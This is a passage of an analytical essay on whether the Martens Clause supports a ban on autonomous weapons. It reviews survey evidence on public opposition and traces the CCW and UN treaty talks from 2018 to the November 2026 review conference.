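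Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons perform worse because he expected such scenarios to increase opposition, as Carpenter had already found. He also thought that many people have no settled view on the subject, so a survey without context records little more than an instinctive reaction, and that politicians and campaigners will eventually supply context.

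Carpenter is right that a wish to protect one's own troops is a poor guide to conscience. In her 2013 survey, most supporters of autonomous weapons gave reasons of that kind, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. But she also accepted that protecting civilians is a moral reason to support the weapons, so her objection would not apply to people who change their minds in order to save civilians.

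Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested this case with 999 Americans. They described a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, in which a commander plans to strike a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can use a drone whose human pilot chooses the target or one whose computer program chooses it. Participants had to say which drone they preferred, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

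Only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone when they knew nothing about the risk. When they learned that both drones were equally risky, the odds of choosing it doubled, which implies that about 13 percent chose it. When they learned that it was somewhat safer for civilians, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies roughly 60 percent. Making it much safer produced no further significant increase.

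Much of the opposition therefore depends on a belief about how well the weapons perform. In a separate survey of 300 people, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 percent of the time, against 37 percent for the piloted one. If the technology improves and people learn of it, many opponents may change sides for humanitarian reasons.

Some of the opposition does not depend on performance, however. A large majority still preferred the human-piloted drone to the autonomous one when both were equally dangerous to civilians, and a substantial minority did so even when the human-piloted drone was more dangerous. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity explained this. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, although 57 percent of people in another of their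 surveys thought legal responsibility would be harder to assign for an autonomous drone. Preferring a human-piloted drone also does not necessarily mean wanting a ban on autonomous ones.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes *Mind over Metal*, a later experimental study by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann. They found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about risk. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

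### Polls after 2018

Ipsos ran further international polls for Human Rights Watch from December 2018 on. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, about 61 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, slightly more than in 2017. In the 2020 poll, 66 percent of opponents said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", and 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable. About 40 percent of all respondents therefore raised the explicitly moral objection, which, as in 2015, was less than a majority.

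*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports more complicated findings. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

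The autonomous defense system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. The respondents also rated, again from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Autonomous defense system is appropriate |
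|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

People agreed strongly with the principle but, on average, mildly accepted a system that seems to violate it. Some may have thought that a human decision to switch the system on was enough control. Others may have agreed with the principle only because it sounds right. The system was also defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect more principled resistance to an offensive one.

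The ratings depended much more on general enthusiasm for AI than on principled opposition to lethal autonomy. With other factors held constant, people one standard deviation above average in that opposition rated the defense system 0.17 points lower, while people one standard deviation above average in their belief in AI's benefits rated it 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses together, principled opposition made almost no difference.

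These averages probably overstate acceptance, because people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. An average above 4 also does not mean that a majority was in favor. The question differed from Ipsos's earlier one, so the results do not show that opposition has fallen since 2018. But they make it harder to treat agreement with a moral principle as a demand to ban every weapon that might breach it.

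### Why regulation would not be enough

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on the development and production of autonomous weapons as well as their use. It considers one milder option in detail, allowing the weapons only where civilians are rare. It rejects this option because the weapons might still damage civilian property there, and because enemy soldiers have dignity too. It also argues that armies could misuse the weapons once they own them, and that the weapons would probably spread to governments and armed groups with no regard for human life.

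The point about property is weak because humanitarian law already tolerates some damage to civilian property in attacks on military targets. The argument from dignity is stronger but applies only to weapons aimed at people. Proliferation is the best of the three objections, because a rule about where an army may use a weapon does not stop someone else from copying or stealing it. But this is a prediction about security, and it would be a reason for a ban even if the Martens Clause did not exist.

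Human Rights Watch also says that regulation would conflict with a widespread public belief that the weapons are morally wrong. Its surveys mostly measured opposition to the weapons and did not offer respondents a choice between a ban and strict limits. The Belgian survey included a direct question about a ban, but covered only one country.

### Whether requiring human control amounts to a ban

Meron's test also covers the views of governments, many of which had used the language of the clause. In April 2018 the African Group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" to let machines decide who dies. Still, only 26 states supported a ban. More than 100 wanted some kind of legally binding instrument, which could have meant regulation instead.

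Human Rights Watch infers an "emerging consensus" from these numbers by arguing that requiring human control is "effectively equivalent" to banning weapons that operate without it. Almost every government that spoke at the April 2018 meeting had stressed the need for human control. If the two are equivalent, all of those governments' statements count as evidence of opposition to fully autonomous weapons, including statements from governments that had not endorsed a ban.

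Requiring human control does amount to banning weapons without it, just as a law requiring brakes on every car bans cars without brakes. Human Rights Watch notes that governments' opinions can help reveal *opinio juris*, but a government that calls human control important may see it as good policy without believing that the law already requires it or wanting a new treaty.

A rule about control may also cover less than the ban that Human Rights Watch proposes. An army could own a weapon that can choose its own targets and promise to keep a person in charge whenever the weapon is used. That would satisfy a rule on use, but not a ban on development and production. China's support for a ban on use alone shows that governments took this difference seriously.

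The equivalence also holds only if everyone means the same thing by control, and Human Rights Watch admits that the term "remains to be defined". At the April 2018 meeting, Pakistan spoke of "direct control and supervision of humans at all times". The European Union wanted humans to make the decisions on lethal force and exert "sufficient control" over their weapons. Greece wanted commanders and operators to remain "on the loop", which usually means that they watch a system and can stop it. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can abort the attack could therefore meet Greece's standard but not Pakistan's.

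## The argument in the campaign and the treaty talks, August 2018 to December 2026

In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic urged the parties to the CCW to agree in November 2018 to negotiate a ban, and to adopt it as a new protocol by the end of 2019. Human Rights Watch (2018) released the report on August 21, six days before the Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva.

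### The 2018 meetings

Bonnie Docherty took the report to a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots briefing for delegates on August 28 and made its argument in the formal session the next day. Several governments had said that the talks should concentrate on whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law. According to the text Human Rights Watch published, she agreed that distinction and proportionality were critical, but pointed out that the Martens Clause is also part of that law. She said that the clause creates a legal obligation to "consider moral implications when assessing new technology", and then that it requires the technology itself to comply with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The speech had the same legal weakness as the report, because a government could accept the first claim and reject the second.

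Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of these weapons, which are selecting and engaging targets. The proposal did not explicitly call for a ban, but Human Rights Watch supported it because the organization regards requiring such control as equivalent to a ban. Docherty asked for at least four weeks of negotiations in 2019 so that states could finish within a year.

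The negotiations never started. The main opponents were the United States and Russia, according to Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). Australia, Israel and South Korea also objected. "Any one state can block any progress," said Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign. In November 2018 the CCW's parties gave the experts seven days of meetings in 2019 but no mandate to negotiate.

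The campaigners used the Martens Clause mainly with diplomats and specialists. Docherty (2018) adapted her Geneva remarks for the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, as *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, with a subtitle that named the clause. In a flyer promoting the report, Human Rights Watch left out the clause and said that killer robots "cross a moral threshold". This moral claim is easier to understand, but it leaves open whether the weapons are already illegal.

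### From a total ban to a mixed treaty

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. None of them quotes the Martens Clause, though according to their introduction, "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the experts' work alongside international law. Two of the principles are that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and that policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology. The latter conflicts with the footnote in *Heed the Call* that counts the weapon itself as an actor with duties under the clause.

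The ICRC had raised ethical concerns in 2018 without asking for a ban. In 2021 it recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It told a CCW review conference that states should prohibit systems that are "unpredictable or designed to target humans" and strictly regulate the rest. Such rules would let a navy use an autonomous system against incoming missiles, within limits, but would prohibit systems designed to target soldiers.

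Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, has adopted a similar policy. It wants to prohibit systems that target people and systems that do not allow meaningful human control, and to regulate the others. The change from 2018 is partly in terminology. *Heed the Call* defined fully autonomous weapons by their lack of meaningful human control, so its ban would not have covered a weapon that people controlled adequately. But the report's press release called regulation one of several "partial measures" that would leave many of the dangers in place, and campaigners now want regulation alongside a ban.

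The mixed approach fits the moral argument better than a total ban did, because it singles out attacks on people, and the objection from dignity applies only to those attacks. It is also probably easier for governments to accept, because it does not threaten defensive weapons they already own.

At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, the parties "stopped short of launching negotiations" on a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular, and reported that campaigners were considering a separate process outside the CCW. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the two governments preferred a code of conduct to a binding agreement.

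In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". This let everyone work on a text without deciding whether it would become law. Russia had shown little interest in the central idea, human control. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in May 2023 that many delegations put it first and added that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

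### Other routes to the same demand

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On October 29, 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

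These votes resemble the evidence Judge Shahabuddeen used in 1996, when he looked for public conscience in Assembly resolutions on nuclear war. But those resolutions condemned the use of a weapon, while the 2023 resolution stressed that states urgently needed to address the problems of autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. A government could vote for that while opposing a ban, so the large majorities are better evidence of concern than of a shared moral judgment.

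Human Rights Watch and the clinic also developed a legal case that does not need the Martens Clause, even if they still believe what they wrote about it in 2018. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published in April 2025, assesses autonomous weapons against the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and against the principles of dignity and nondiscrimination. Human rights law applies to policing and in peacetime, whereas the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict. Human rights law also gives dignity a firmer legal basis than the clause does, because states have accepted treaties that protect it.

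### The clause in the draft text

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, first circulated in 2024. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of that draft dated December 18, 2025, contains the Martens Clause almost in full.

This is weak evidence that *Heed the Call* influenced the draft. The preamble of the CCW has contained nearly the same sentence since 1980, and people writing a possible protocol to that convention had good reason to reuse it. Other echoes of the clause's language don't establish influence either. The African Group called the weapons contrary to public conscience in April 2018, four months before the report came out. Delegates did hear the report's argument, since Human Rights Watch distributed it in Geneva and Docherty presented it in the formal session.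 Evidence of influence would be a government adopting the report's reading of the clause or changing its position because of the report.

Unlike the report's argument, the draft's prohibitions do not depend on the Martens Clause, which appears earlier in a section of general reminders about humanitarian law. The prohibitions cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. They also cover uses whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

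The draft treats human judgment and control as a way to ensure that armies comply with the law. *Heed the Call* also gave moral reasons for requiring a human to decide, even where a machine might obey every rule. The draft calls for "due regard for ethical considerations" when commanders operate the weapons, but this is far weaker than an obligation to meet an ethical standard. In the draft, the experts also agreed with the report's critics that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

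A new treaty could weaken the report's argument. Human Rights Watch says that the Martens Clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. If states adopted a weak protocol on these weapons, a government could argue that the clause no longer applied. Repeating the clause in the protocol would make that argument harder, because it would preserve the clause's protection for whatever the protocol leaves out.

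### The fight over human control in 2026

By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number passed 70 during the experts' March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. But Russia and the United States were among those still opposed to new binding rules. They argued that existing law was sufficient, according to a Reuters story that ThePrint carried that month.

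The United States also rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this wording would not protect civilians. Some governments complained that concepts such as human control do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards could deal with the problems of this century. The two sides in the debate on the Martens Clause likewise disagree about whether to focus on what the law already contains or on what it lacks.

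*Heed the Call* treated the near-universal support for human control as an emerging consensus against fully autonomous weapons. The March 2026 dispute makes that inference look premature, because a government can praise human control in a speech and still resist the phrase when it might become an obligation.

Varella connects the American position with a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The US defense department had pressed the company to relax terms forbidding its use in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. Amodei was objecting to the performance of current technology, so his argument supports limits on autonomous weapons now but not a permanent ban on moral grounds.

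In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a binding treaty. They wanted it to prohibit both unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The experts' draft did not then prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding that prohibition and restoring a rule from earlier drafts that limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

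The ICRC defended the ban on targeting people mostly by predicting what would happen without it. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not create a serious risk of unlawful harm, including to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups might acquire them. These are good reasons for a ban, and a government can accept them whatever it thinks of the Martens Clause. Heller might answer the point about unlawful harm by asking whether human soldiers would do better.

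Docherty spoke to the experts again on September 1, eight years after she had presented the report to them. In the statement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework" and urged states to adopt it or something stronger. She wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that target people, but said that this could wait for negotiations. She did not mention the Martens Clause. The speech was short and dealt with the details of a draft, so the omission does not mean that Human Rights Watch has abandoned the argument, but she evidently thought other arguments were more likely to persuade governments that week.

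Docherty also asked the experts to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". They adopted their report by consensus on September 4. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week and referred to "control and human judgment", according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If he was following the report's wording, the experts did not make the change Docherty had requested. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the experts had deleted important paragraphs. Its delegate said the result was "quite below our expectations" but good enough to begin negotiations.

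Russia welcomed the report but opposed using it in that way. It wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to remain a place for discussion, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It now called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, an argument that competes with the report's appeal to humanity. Britain, Austria and China spoke next, and none of them relied on the Martens Clause.

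### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and wanted a binding treaty finished within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

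That was a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, but it does not show that support had grown since 2018. Human Rights Watch had already counted more than 100 states in favor of some kind of binding instrument when it wrote *Heed the Call*. The earlier count probably relied more on statements by regional groups, which individual members may not have firmly supported. The clear change was that supporters now had an agreed text to work from.

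Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons "are not weapons of the future." Activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet in large numbers, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In 2018 Human Rights Watch had wanted states to ban such weapons before anyone fielded them, as they had done with blinding lasers. The laser precedent becomes less useful as armies acquire autonomous weapons and come to depend on them.

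Russia led the opposition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account, which describes "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics" from the first day. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. The United States said that Presidents Trump and Xi had that same week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. It remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty and proposed a five-year timetable. Docherty dismissed the timetable, saying that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

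Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and other countries also resisted a treaty, as Russia and the United States did, and favored a nonbinding agreement, according to the same account. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were at least willing to consider one. The opponents of a treaty therefore included several democracies whose citizens had told pollsters that they disliked autonomous weapons. This is a difficulty for a theory that looks for public conscience in the views of governments and the public together.

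The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, after all-night negotiations. The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But any party can still block agreement on the text, which may be a political declaration.

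The foreign ministry of Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release (reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the agreement, but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

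In August, the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. On November 18, in the middle of the conference, it warned in the title of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states "must act now to preserve meaningful human control". The parties then agreed to a drafting process with a later deadline and no promise of binding rules.

Some campaigners want to pursue the issue outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of advanced technology, wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), "We must take the issue elsewhere." There is also a possible route within the convention. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reminded governments that they could make a formal proposal under the convention's articles if consensus failed. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties, numbering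 at least 18, to have a conference called on a new protocol. That would put the subject on a new agenda, but reluctant governments would not have to join any resulting protocol.

A treaty negotiated elsewhere would have the same limitation. Docherty worked on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated through the General Assembly without the nuclear powers. Its preamble declares any use of nuclear weapons abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.
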